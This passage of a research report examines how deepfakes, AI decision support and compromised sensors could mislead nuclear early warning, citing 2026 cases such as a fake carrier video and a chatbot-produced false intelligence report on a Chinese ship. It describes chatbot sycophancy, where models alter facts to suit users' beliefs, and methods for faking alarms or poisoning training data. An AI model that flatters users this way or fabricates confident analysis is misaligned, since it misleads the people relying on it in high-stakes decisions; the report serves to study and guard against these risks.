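At least one fake reached a person who can order a nuclear launch. In March, President Trump said he had seen footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire and had called a general to ask about it. Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier* reports that the general told him nobody had fired a bullet at the ship. He presumably saw the footage on social media, according to V2 Radio's *Trump fooled by fake AI video*.

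Trump blamed Iran and AI, but it is not clear who made the footage or which of several circulating clips he saw. Full Fact used a watermark to identify one image as made with Google's AI tools. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, found that another clip appeared to come from a video game and had first gone online in June 2025, during an earlier war. The game's designers presumably did not mean to deceive anyone, but whoever reposted the clip made it deceptive by choosing a new caption, time and audience.

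The fakes kept circulating after the correction. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) debunked a video that had been online since at least March and was spreading again as evidence of a new strike.

### Could a deepfake mislead a leader about an attack?

Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in Foreign Affairs in December 2025 that deepfakes could mislead people making nuclear decisions. Trump, who alone can order an American nuclear strike, sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. If the warning system detected a threat, officials would try to verify it with unclassified sources as well as secret ones. They might look at foreign leaders' recent statements and check social media and foreign news for accounts from people on the ground, all of which can be fabricated.

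Dumbacher fears that after watching a deepfake, a leader could mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on American allies. Policymakers may also trust what they see on their own devices more than they trust intelligence assessments. The carrier episode three months later supports part of the argument, because the false footage evidently reached the president before the military's information did.

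The main reply is that leaders learn of a missile attack from warning satellites and radars, not from public media, and no video can create a radar track. The carrier episode also supports this, because one call to the military exposed the fake.

In calm times, fabricated information on social media is unlikely to cause a launch on warning, because if the sensors detect nothing, the warning chain gives the president no missile attack to respond to. The risk is greater when people use context to interpret what the sensors report. In the usual account of the 1960 Thule alarm, an officer at NORAD doubted the alarm because the Soviet leader was in New York. False information about a leader's movements or orders could undermine this kind of check. Bruce Blair wrote that in a crisis NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as a sensor. If he was right, fabricated intelligence could have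 counted towards high confidence in an attack.

How easily a fake can be disproved also depends on its subject. The United States can quickly find out whether one of its own ships is burning, but it has no equally reliable way to find out whether a foreign leader has secretly ordered an attack, so a faked recording of such an order would be much harder to disprove. Sensors help least with slower decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons first in a regional war, because there is nothing for them to check. Leaders then depend more on intelligence and other reports, though they usually have longer to check them.

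Fakes could also do harm without convincing anyone. In passages republished in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin argues that a flood of plausible false leads overloads analysts, who have to treat each one as potentially important. In *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, Tucker (2026) reports that a leader of the US special operations forces raised a similar concern in August 2026, warning that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely.

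Public fact-checking is too slow to help with a missile warning. Chopra describes a fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing. After 20 hours on the social network X, it had 10 million views and no correction attached. One appeared a few hours later. A leader with 15 minutes to decide would have to rely on analysts who already knew the clip was false, or ignore public video.

On the available evidence, a deepfake alone is unlikely to cause a launch on warning. It could more plausibly help start or worsen a crisis, or make a false alarm from the sensors look credible.

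### Who would gain from faking an attack

Most people who make fake war content have no interest in nuclear warning. Some want to spread propaganda, and others want money, since X pays some users according to how much attention their posts attract. A network of X accounts that posted AI-generated content about the Iran war drew more than a billion views, according to research that Chopra cites.

Faking a nuclear attack requires a much stranger motive, because a state that made its rival believe an attack was under way would risk real retaliation. Three kinds of fabricator might still see an advantage.

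A third party might fabricate a warning to start a war between two other countries, which Cold War strategists called a catalytic war. Unlike the other two kinds of fabricator, it gains if the victim launches. Cimbala and Lowther note that an intruder in a computer network can pose as someone else, whereas investigators would almost certainly identify a state that carried out a real nuclear attack. But the third party would have to deceive a major power's warning system, and might itself suffer from the resulting war. That leaves few candidates other than terrorists who do not care about the consequences, and they are less likely than a state to have the skills. A third party could provoke a crisis far more easily by faking speeches or atrocities.

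A state might fake an attack warning to see how a rival reacts. The rival would not have to be fully convinced, because even an alarm that officers soon dismissed could reveal something. During a false alarm in June 1980, for example, bomber crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off. But a state can learn much of the same from ordinary missile tests and exercises, which it can defend as routine. Faking an attack would add a risk of war and, if the rival discovered the deception, a serious diplomatic crisis.

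An attacker might want to train the defender to ignore alarms. War on the Rocks suggests that an attacker could secretly cause the false alarms that make operators reluctant to declare an emergency. This works only if the defender keeps finding that the alarms are false without discovering that someone is causing them. A defender who discovered this would suspect preparations for an attack and become more alert.

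The method is also risky for the attacker. If each serious alarm carried a 1 percent chance of provoking a launch, ten would carry a combined chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 percent. Smaller nuisance alarms would be safer, but the attacker could not easily tell whether they were making the operators careless. War on the Rocks gives no example of an enemy doing this to a nuclear warning system, and the other two motives are just as speculative.

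The dirty bomb claims suggest a better-supported motive, which is to create a pretext. A state that invents a threat to excuse its next move only needs its own citizens, or countries that have not taken sides, to believe the story or be unsure about it. It does not need to fool the enemy's sensors or commanders.

### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

Once people know that evidence can be fabricated, they may reject real evidence. This gives an advantage to anyone who wants to deny the truth, which researchers call the "liar's dividend".

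In March 2026, rumours spread that an Iranian strike had killed or injured Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. People shared a fake video of a man who looked like him lying on rubble, and PolitiFact found signs that it had been made with AI. When Netanyahu gave a press conference, a trick of the light made him appear to have six fingers, and many viewers concluded that the footage was AI-generated. He then posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands, and people called that fake too.

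Software made the confusion worse. One AI detection tool rated the genuine coffee shop video as 96.9 percent AI-generated, while others classified it as real. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that Grok, X's chatbot, called the apparent sixth finger a "classic AI artifact". A detection tool set to catch more fakes also rejects more genuine material, just as a more sensitive missile sensor produces more false alarms.

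Leaders can make the same mistake, or exploit it. In the same month that Trump called a general to ask about a false video of a burning carrier, he publicly wrote that Iran's explosive-laden "kamikaze boats" did not exist and that footage of them was false. But Reuters had verified images of such boats, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, according to a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Outsiders cannot know whether he believed what he wrote.

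If warning officers dismissed real evidence of a missile attack as fake, they would miss the attack. Officers who see a threatening track already consider whether glare, faulty equipment or a harmless rocket caused it. The possibility of deliberate deception gives them another reason to doubt the track, and an attacker could encourage that doubt without tampering with the warning system. In a hypothetical scenario published in War on the Rocks, an enemy uses false information to persuade American operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite.

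Distrust could also have the opposite effect and make leaders quicker to strike. Cimbala and Lowther worry that presidents who suspect disinformation may lose the patience leaders showed in Cold War crises, and may prefer to strike before they lose the data they still trust. No experiment or historical case shows which reaction is more likely in a nuclear crisis. It probably depends on what the leader already expected, because someone who thinks an attack is coming can dismiss reassuring evidence as fake just as easily as alarming evidence.

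Correctly identifying a fake can still mislead people about whether the event happened. After a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack that AFP found was very likely AI-generated. Anyone who concluded from the fake picture that there had been no strike would have been wrong. Similarly, officers who discover a fabricated item among the evidence for an attack have ruled out only that item, and still have to find out whether the satellites and radars are detecting real missiles.

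## What AI adds to warning, and how people treat its output

Software already helps officers identify what satellites and radars are detecting. Supporters of AI in NC3 hope that newer methods will do this faster and with fewer mistakes, giving leaders more time to decide. Whether that happens depends on where in the warning chain commanders use AI and how carefully people check its output.

### What is in use and what is planned

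The word "AI" covers several kinds of program. The oldest kind follows rules that programmers wrote, such as a rule to report any object above a certain speed and altitude. A machine learning program finds patterns in a large set of examples. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, produces new text, images or audio. Engineers can read a rule and see why it triggered, but they often can't fully explain the output of a program that learned from data.

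American nuclear warning already uses rule-based AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, research institutes and elsewhere. It reports that the United States uses rule-based programs to combine data from several command centres for early warning, and is probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI. The federation's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* also reports that early warning sensors use simpler forms of AI. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the current systems as semi-automated because software detects and tracks possible launches while people interpret the results. These accounts give no error rates, so they don't show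 how well the software performs.

AI decision support is still mostly a plan. In 2025, Strategic Command's annual statement to Congress included a section on NC3 and AI for the first time. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said that people would keep the final say over nuclear use. Saltini and colleagues expect AI's main roles to be in warning and decision support, and they think it highly likely that the military has already begun adding advanced AI. The evidence that it has begun is thin. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories, but that work concerns research tasks and the models' own risks, and does not show that anyone has connected a model to the warning system.

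In June, however, Scharre and Depp (2026) said in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They added that some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American agencies had used AI to test whether an enemy's AI could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes. Such work could make it harder to plant false data in the warning chain, but it does not help an officer decide whether a particular attack is real.

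The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, released the most detailed public plan in September 2026. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the unit asks companies for software to combine satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) presents the project as an aid to missile defence. The request never mentions nuclear weapons, but the data would overlap with what nuclear warning officers use.

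| Use of AI | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs that combine warning data | In use | Federation of American Scientists |
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches | In use | Agahi |
| Machine learning to reject false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattack | Under way | Scharre and Depp |
| One system to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Requested in September 2026, nuclear use not mentioned | Defense Innovation Unit |
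| Decision support for nuclear commanders | A stated aim | Saltini and colleagues |
| Generative AI inside NC3 | Unconfirmed | Federation of American Scientists |

Scharre and Depp's judgement is only partly reassuring. As Shanahan explains, many intelligence systems outside NC3 feed information into it, and intelligence analysis is one of the areas where the Pentagon is adopting AI fastest. A president could therefore receive an AI-assisted intelligence report in a nuclear crisis even if nobody had added AI to the warning system itself.

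### Whether AI buys time

The main argument for using AI in warning is that it would give the leader more time to decide. AI can process sensor data faster than people and may make fewer errors, so the leader would receive a reliable assessment sooner. Each step of this argument could fail separately.

#### Faster processing

Computers sort through large amounts of data faster than people can. The Defense Innovation Unit wants information on an operator's screen within 5 seconds of its arrival, and preferably within 2.

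But data processing takes up little of the decision window. In the time budget for an intercontinental missile, the crew had about two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, and conferring and reaching the president took about five. If software did the crew's whole job instantly, a president with 14 to 18 minutes to decide would have 16 to 20. Processing data in 2 seconds instead of 5 would make no practical difference to a president, although it might to an automated missile defence system.

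Software also can't shorten the physical delays. A radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, however quickly a computer analyses the echo. The conferences take time mainly because people have to talk, so AI would shorten them only if the officers had less to discuss or skipped some of the discussion.

Faster processing might do more good by resolving false alarms before they reach the president. In the model that Barrett and colleagues use, cutting the average time to resolve a false alarm from 3 minutes to 2 would reduce the share still unresolved after 6 minutes from 13.5 to 5 percent, and after 12 minutes from 1.8 to about 0.25 percent. A president might gain very little extra time but would face fewer unresolved alarms.

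#### Fewer errors

Agahi describes several ways AI could make warnings more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches, or check sensor readings for odd patterns that suggest broken equipment.

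Some of these methods would probably have helped with past false alarms. A program trained on many falling rocket bodies might have recognised the one that a radar mistook for a submarine-launched missile in October 1979. The faulty chip of June 1980 corrupted NORAD's outgoing messages, so a program would have had to compare those messages with the sensor data to catch the fault.

The harder problem is the lack of examples for training a machine learning program, because nobody has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack. Developers have data from missile tests and space launches, which should help a program recognise a rocket. Those data are much less help in recognising a large attack, in which hundreds of missiles might rise at once while the enemy jams radars, releases decoys and attacks satellites. The specialists at the workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high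 and real data are scarce, and a nuclear attack is an extreme case of both.

The same shortage makes testing difficult. To be 95 percent confident that a program misses fewer than 1 percent of attacks, testers would have to simulate about 300 independent, realistic attacks, and the program would have to catch every one. A program that misses 1 percent of attacks would still catch all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Defense Innovation Unit says it will favour companies that can generate or use synthetic data, artificial data made to resemble the real thing. Such data can fill the gap only as well as its designers can guess how an enemy would attack.

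Training a warning program on simulated attacks could create a further weakness. Such a program would probably have rated NORAD's test scenario of November 1979 as highly likely to be real. Officers found that it was not real by checking whether the satellites and radars had detected anything, which did not require them to judge how realistic the attack looked.

AI systems often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data, and opponents can exploit this. According to the workshop's background paper, changes too small for a person to notice can fool an AI system. Someone who can tamper with the training data can also plant errors in advance, which researchers call data poisoning. A fabricated signal may therefore fool even a system that rarely raises false alarms in ordinary conditions.

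Even a perfect missile detector would not establish whether a launch is a genuine threat. Agahi points out that this judgment requires political and military context that an AI system may lack. In 1995, radar crews detected a real Norwegian rocket, but they needed the notice Norway had sent weeks earlier to know it was not an attack.

#### Minutes returned to the leader

Even if AI saved two minutes without adding errors, the president might not get them, because other people could use them first. Officers might spend them waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report, which could be the best use. Or they might present the attack options two minutes sooner and expect an answer two minutes sooner, which would give the president no extra time to decide.

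Some specialists at the workshop worried that AI analysis might encourage quicker decisions and so leave leaders with less time than before. Recent conventional military practice gives some support to this concern. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool whose main attraction was speed. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, the Pentagon's Maven system helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One was the school in Minab, which was probably hit because someone had fed the system outdated data. More than 150 people died there. Maven's maker, Palantir, later changed the system so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations. In that campaign, American forces seem to have used faster analysis to strike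 more targets sooner rather than to check each one more carefully.

The comparison is limited because commanders in a conventional war often gain by acting before the enemy can move. A president considering launch on warning has a deadline set by the incoming missiles and gains little by deciding well before it. A military could make the earlier assessment useful by adopting a rule that reserves any saved time for checking the warning.

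Saving time could create a new danger in submarine attacks. A missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away arrives so soon that launching on warning is barely possible. If AI saved two minutes, planners might decide that launching on warning had become feasible. The president would then have two minutes to make a decision that would not otherwise arise, with almost no time to discover a false alarm.

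The workshop's participants noted that changes in doctrine or organisation might gain as much time as AI with less risk, but that nobody had compared the two. They also knew of no agreed US method for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. It is therefore plausible that AI would gain time in some false alarms, but the case that it would generally give the president more time is weak.

### How sensor fusion can weaken dual phenomenology

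Sensor fusion can make warning more accurate, but it can also undermine the two-sensor rule of dual phenomenology. Under that rule, one group or program assesses the satellite data, another assesses the radar data, and commanders see whether they agree. A fused system may instead combine the measurements before assessing them and produce a single judgement, such as "attack, 99 percent".

There is a good case for fusion, because two separate yes-or-no votes discard information about whether each sensor was nearly certain or barely over its threshold. The table compares two ways of combining a pair of sensors that have independent errors and are each as good as the stronger one in the detection tables (d = 5). One requires both sensors to pass a threshold, and the other adds their scores. Both are set to raise one false alarm in a million judgements.

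| | Both sensors must report | One fused score |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from ordinary noise | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Missed attacks | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| Satellite score of 7, radar score of 0 | No alarm | Alarm |

With ordinary noise, the fused system is clearly better, since it misses less than a fifth as many attacks for the same number of false alarms. But the last row shows that one sensor can trigger a false alarm on its own. A real missile scores 5 on average and a harmless event scores 0. If glare, a fault or a fabricated signal makes the satellite score 7 while the radar detects nothing unusual, the fused system still reports an attack, because the satellite's very high score makes up for the radar's low one. The two-sensor rule would block that alarm. Designers could reduce the danger by limiting how much one sensor can contribute, but they would give up some of the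 fused system's accuracy.

#### The Chinese case

The fullest public discussion of this problem concerns China. Richter and Tom argue in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (April 2026) that the Chinese military probably tries to reduce false alarms with better technology, because political or procedural safeguards would slow its response.

Several Chinese sources appear to give speed and detecting attacks priority over avoiding false alarms. A 2020 Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but barely mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a Chinese source praised a research director in the missile force for removing security measures that slowed command procedures.

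The second group is about fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one output. Researchers linked to the Korla missile test complex, in the western region of Xinjiang, designed a fusion system to make missile detection faster and more automatic. Studies from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models for fusion. Other Chinese analysts expect AI to improve the quality of warning data, help separate real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time.

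Richter and Tom explain how sensor fusion could undermine a two-sensor check even if China formally had one. Commanders can confirm that two kinds of sensor agree only if they can trace each detection back to its source, and a fused result can make that difficult. With missiles possibly on the way, operators might accept a confident fused result instead of waiting for two independent assessments. Richter and Tom also list as an advantage that fusion keeps working when one sensor fails. This is useful in a real attack, but the system can then report an attack based only on the remaining sensor.

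Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusing data does not prove that China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that secrecy prevents a confident judgement. Chinese researchers do study false alarms, including what causes them in infrared satellites and how combining several scans can reduce them. A retired Chinese colonel has also publicly warned that putting nuclear forces on higher alert makes false alarms more likely.

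They also say they would judge China's safeguards to be stronger if fused results were only advisory for operators, if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more, or if China used a separate algorithm for each kind of sensor. They found few of these signs in Chinese journals.

The concern is reasonable, but the evidence shows more about what interests Chinese researchers than about what Chinese warning officers do. The 904 writings covered AI in general and are now at least eight years old. The United States also combines warning data, using rule-based methods, and now wants an AI system that would combine much more. Research on fusion is therefore not enough to show that a country has abandoned dual phenomenology.

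#### A separate algorithm for each sensor

Analysing satellite and radar data with separate algorithms would preserve the second check while keeping many of AI's benefits. Each algorithm would use only one kind of data and report its result separately. Officers could still use a fused picture to track missiles or estimate their targets, as long as they never counted it as confirmation of an attack.

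The two programs would also have to be trained separately and run on separate computers. If the same developers trained both on the same simulated attacks, both might learn the same mistake. If both ran on one computer, a single fault or intruder could corrupt them together.

The Defense Innovation Unit's request requires the system to record where each piece of information came from ("data provenance"), give confidence scores and explain its reasoning. An officer could then check whether an alarm rested on one sensor or two. This safeguard is weaker than a rule that withholds confirmation until both sensors report, because it depends on the officer checking the record. The same request also asks for software that can feed its results directly into automated command systems.

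### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst's AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report, which circulated in the US military, claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

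*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the result in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

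Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to the CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They called it off after finding that the chatbot had made a mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

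That last judgement came from one anonymous person. Boarding the ship could have caused a serious crisis between two nuclear powers, but both governments would have had to make many more decisions before it led to war. The entire account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that its destination is unknown.

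The public also doesn't know which chatbot the analyst used, what the analyst asked it, or what made officials take a second look. The last of these matters most. If a required check caught the error, the safeguards worked, though very late, but if one person happened to become suspicious, the next such report might get through.

This incident belongs with the equipment faults and honest errors rather than the fabricated signals, since nothing suggests that the analyst or anyone else meant to deceive. It also falls outside this report's definition of a nuclear false alarm, because no satellite or radar indicated an attack, no leader had a decision window, and the report concerned cargo rather than incoming missiles.

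The 2026 error is still relevant to nuclear warning because AI put a false conclusion into the same format as a real intelligence report, much as NORAD's equipment put false numbers into the same message format as a real warning in June 1980. People exposed both errors by going back to the underlying data, but the random missile counts of 1980 already looked wrong, while a chatbot can make a wrong answer fluent and consistent.

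Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who studies crisis simulations at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources. CNN also reported that different parts of the American military and intelligence community use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying the results.

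### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to overlook what it did not flag. In missile warning, officers could endorse a false alarm caused by a computer error, or miss a real attack because the computer did not flag it and nobody looked at the raw data.

Keating calls the Chinese ship incident a textbook example. That is plausible, but the public account doesn't show why the analyst failed to catch the error. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much or run short of time. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations better than a single incident can.

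#### The nine-country experiment

The largest such experiment on a security decision is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn compared how readily people switched based on their knowledge of AI and how the advice was described.

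People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent or well tested.

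For a command post, this suggests that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none if it gave officers confidence without teaching them how the system fails. The evidence is indirect, because the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, and no lives depended on their answers. Warning officers are trained, and their procedures require them to consult others. They also face more pressure, which could make them either more careful or more willing to rely on the machine.

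#### Newer evidence on chatbots

Two studies from early 2026 examined chatbots, which are closer to what the analyst in the ship incident used. In January, researchers at the Wharton business school found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results or using their own judgement (Defense One, 2026). Some relied on the AI's answer even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". In February, a Princeton paper found that chatbots' habit of agreeing with users, known as sycophancy, gives people false confidence and reinforces what they already believe.

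Sycophancy is a particular problem for intelligence in a crisis. An analyst who already suspects an attack may ask an AI model a leading question and receive an answer that supports the suspicion. If the analyst counts that answer as new evidence, they count the same belief twice. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu describes a warning in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, about AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

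These findings apply more directly to decision support, where an officer might ask an AI system for an explanation or a recommendation, than to radar track classification. A program that classifies radar tracks doesn't converse with its operator or adjust its output to please anyone.

#### Evidence from war

Some evidence also comes from real military decisions. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli magazine *+972* on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify suspected Hamas members as bombing targets in Gaza. According to *+972*, personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war, although it made errors up to 10 percent of the time.

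Lavender is a worrying precedent, because the people involved knew that their decisions could kill. But people may accept a machine's output without checking it because of their commanders' decisions as well as inattention. Commanders can set a pace that leaves no time to check, or decide that a certain number of mistakes is acceptable. No commander could treat a 10 percent error rate as acceptable for nuclear launches, so officers would probably have stronger reasons to question the machine.

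#### Why a little deference matters

Automation bias weakens human oversight more than one might expect. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 cases, and an officer who checks the raw data carefully would wrongly agree one time in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one case in 100,000.

If the officer accepts the system's verdict without checking 10 percent of the time, the chance of wrongly agreeing rises from 1 percent to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9 percent, so joint errors become about 11 times as common. If the officer defers 80 percent of the time, joint errors become about 80 times as common, and the human check removes only a fifth of the machine's false alarms. The officer is still in the loop in both cases, so the pledges by several nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not determine how effective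 that control would be.

Officers who distrust AI may also ignore a correct warning, a danger that the workshop's background paper describes alongside overreliance. Simply telling crews to trust the machine less would therefore prevent some false alarms but cause missed attacks, much like raising a detection threshold. The better goal is for officers to distrust it when it is likely to be wrong, which requires them to know when that is.

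None of the studies described here tested missile warning crews. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a risk framework recommends testing AI systems with human operators in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. A useful test for warning crews would secretly include some wrong outputs, both false alarms and missed attacks, and measure how often crews caught each kind with two minutes to decide and with ten.

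## How a short window and fabricated data interact

A short decision window leaves little time to find an error that a fabricator has tried to hide. Extending the earlier crisis example gives a rough idea of how much worse the two problems are together. The inputs are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Adding fabrication to the crisis example

In that example, the chance of a real attack was 1 in 1,000 on each day of a crisis. An alarm from both satellites and radar was 99 percent likely to be true, because noise triggered both only about once in 100,000 days.

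Now suppose that a fabricated attack also has some chance each day of getting past both kinds of sensor. Bayes' rule then gives:

probability that the alarm is true = A ÷ (A + N + F)

A is the daily chance that a real attack sets off both sensors (0.00098 in a crisis), N is the chance that noise does (0.00001), and F is the chance that a fabrication does.

| Daily chance of a fabrication that passes both sensors | Alarm is true, crisis | Alarm is true, calm |
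|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 1% |

A chance of 1 in 10,000 a day is ten times the chance of a false alarm from noise, so better sensors would hardly help. If radar wrongly confirmed only a tenth as many of the satellites' false alarms, the 90 percent would rise only to 91.

The fall from 99 to 90 percent could change a decision. If a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the earlier rule justifies launching only above 91 percent.

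The chance that an alarm is false depends mostly on how F, the probability of a fabricated warning, compares with A, the probability of a real attack. When they are equal, the alarm is about as likely to be false as true, however good the sensors are. The values of F and A are both guesses, and F combines the chance that someone tries to fabricate a warning with the chance that the attempt works.

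History limits F only loosely. If F were a constant 1 in 1,000 a day, about 22 fabrications would have succeeded in the past 60 years, and nobody has publicly reported one. But a fabricator might act only in a crisis. At the same daily rate, the chance of a successful fabrication during a 30-day crisis is only 3 percent, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence about the rate during crises.

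### Why more confirmation may not help

Officers who doubt an alarm will look for another report that confirms it. This works well against noise, but it works against fabrication only if the new report comes by a route that the fabricator does not control.

If a third sensor sends its data through the same compromised computer, the screen will show an attack whether the attack is real or fabricated, so the third report cannot help officers tell the two apart. In the worst case in the table, more such reports could at most remove the remaining noise, which would raise the probability from 49.2 to 49.5 percent.

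Even a mediocre outside check would help far more. If it exposed 90 percent of fabrications and wrongly contradicted 1 percent of real attacks, an alarm that passed it would be 91 percent likely to be true.

Whether a source is independent of the false data depends on where that data entered the system. The American warning system sends each event message over several communication paths, and software deletes the duplicates, according to Hayes. The extra copies make delivery more likely but add no evidence that the message is true. Sensor crews can also report by voice if the data lines or the central computers fail. A call to the crew would expose false data planted in those lines or computers, but if someone had altered the data before it reached the crew, the crew would repeat the error.

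Shaw and colleagues describe an AI safeguard with the same problem, a "multi-model rule" under which several different models vote on a warning. Voting should catch one model's hallucination, but if all the models receive the same falsified data, they may well agree, and their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

### What one compromised sensor can do

Engineers call a sensor "Byzantine" if an adversary controls what it reports. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013) modelled a centre that collects yes-or-no reports from many sensors. The centre is given the fraction of sensors that an adversary controls, but not which ones they are.

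They proved that the adversary must control half the sensors to make the centre "blind". Suppose honest sensors report an attack 99 percent of the time when there is one and 1 percent of the time when there is not. If half the sensors always reverse their reports, a sensor picked at random will report an attack 50 percent of the time whether or not there is one. The reports then contain no information, and the centre can do no better than rely on its prior probability.

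When a system has two families of sensors, compromising one compromises half of them. The comparison with the model is loose, because the model assumes identical sensors with independent errors, and officers may know that one family is harder to corrupt. Still, if the satellites report an attack and the radars do not, officers cannot tell from the two reports alone which is false.

Under dual phenomenology, a reported attack is not believed when the two types of sensor disagree. A fabricator must therefore deceive both types to create a false alarm, while an attacker hiding real missiles only has to suppress the warning from one.

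Someone who controlled only the radar data could also create a false two-sensor alarm by waiting for the satellites to report a launch by mistake and then adding a matching radar track. In the example, the satellites raise a false alarm every 100 days on average, so there is a 26 percent chance of at least one in a 30-day crisis. Officers would think the two-sensor alarm was 99 percent likely to be true, but it would be no more likely to be true than a satellite alarm alone, which is 9 percent. The fabricator would have to react within minutes and match the apparent launch point, which would be very hard.

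#### The cost in time

*Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) calculates how much delay one compromised sensor can cause. It starts with a standard method that adds up the evidence from all the sensors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the delay if no sensor is compromised, but the same reduction multiplies the delay by about ten if an adversary controls one sensor.

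Their formulas imply that a centre with three sensors, one of them compromised, that limited false alarms to an average of one a day would need at least ten hours to detect a real change, long after a missile would have landed.

Bayraktar and Lai propose ignoring the first alarm and waiting for a second sensor to raise one. Extra caution then adds little delay again, but the method requires at least three sensors, with fewer than half compromised. With only two, the compromised sensor can withhold its alarm, so the second alarm never comes. Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, studied methods for larger numbers of compromised sensors, but the user must first set an upper limit on that number, and officers in a nuclear crisis would have little basis for choosing one.

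*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes another approach, which is to identify the compromised sensor by counting how often each sensor's reports differ from the combined result. But an attacker can avoid detection by having compromised sensors send their real readings some of the time, as *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* points out. Someone faking a nuclear attack might need only one false report, which would leave no earlier discrepancies to count.

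### Adding the clock

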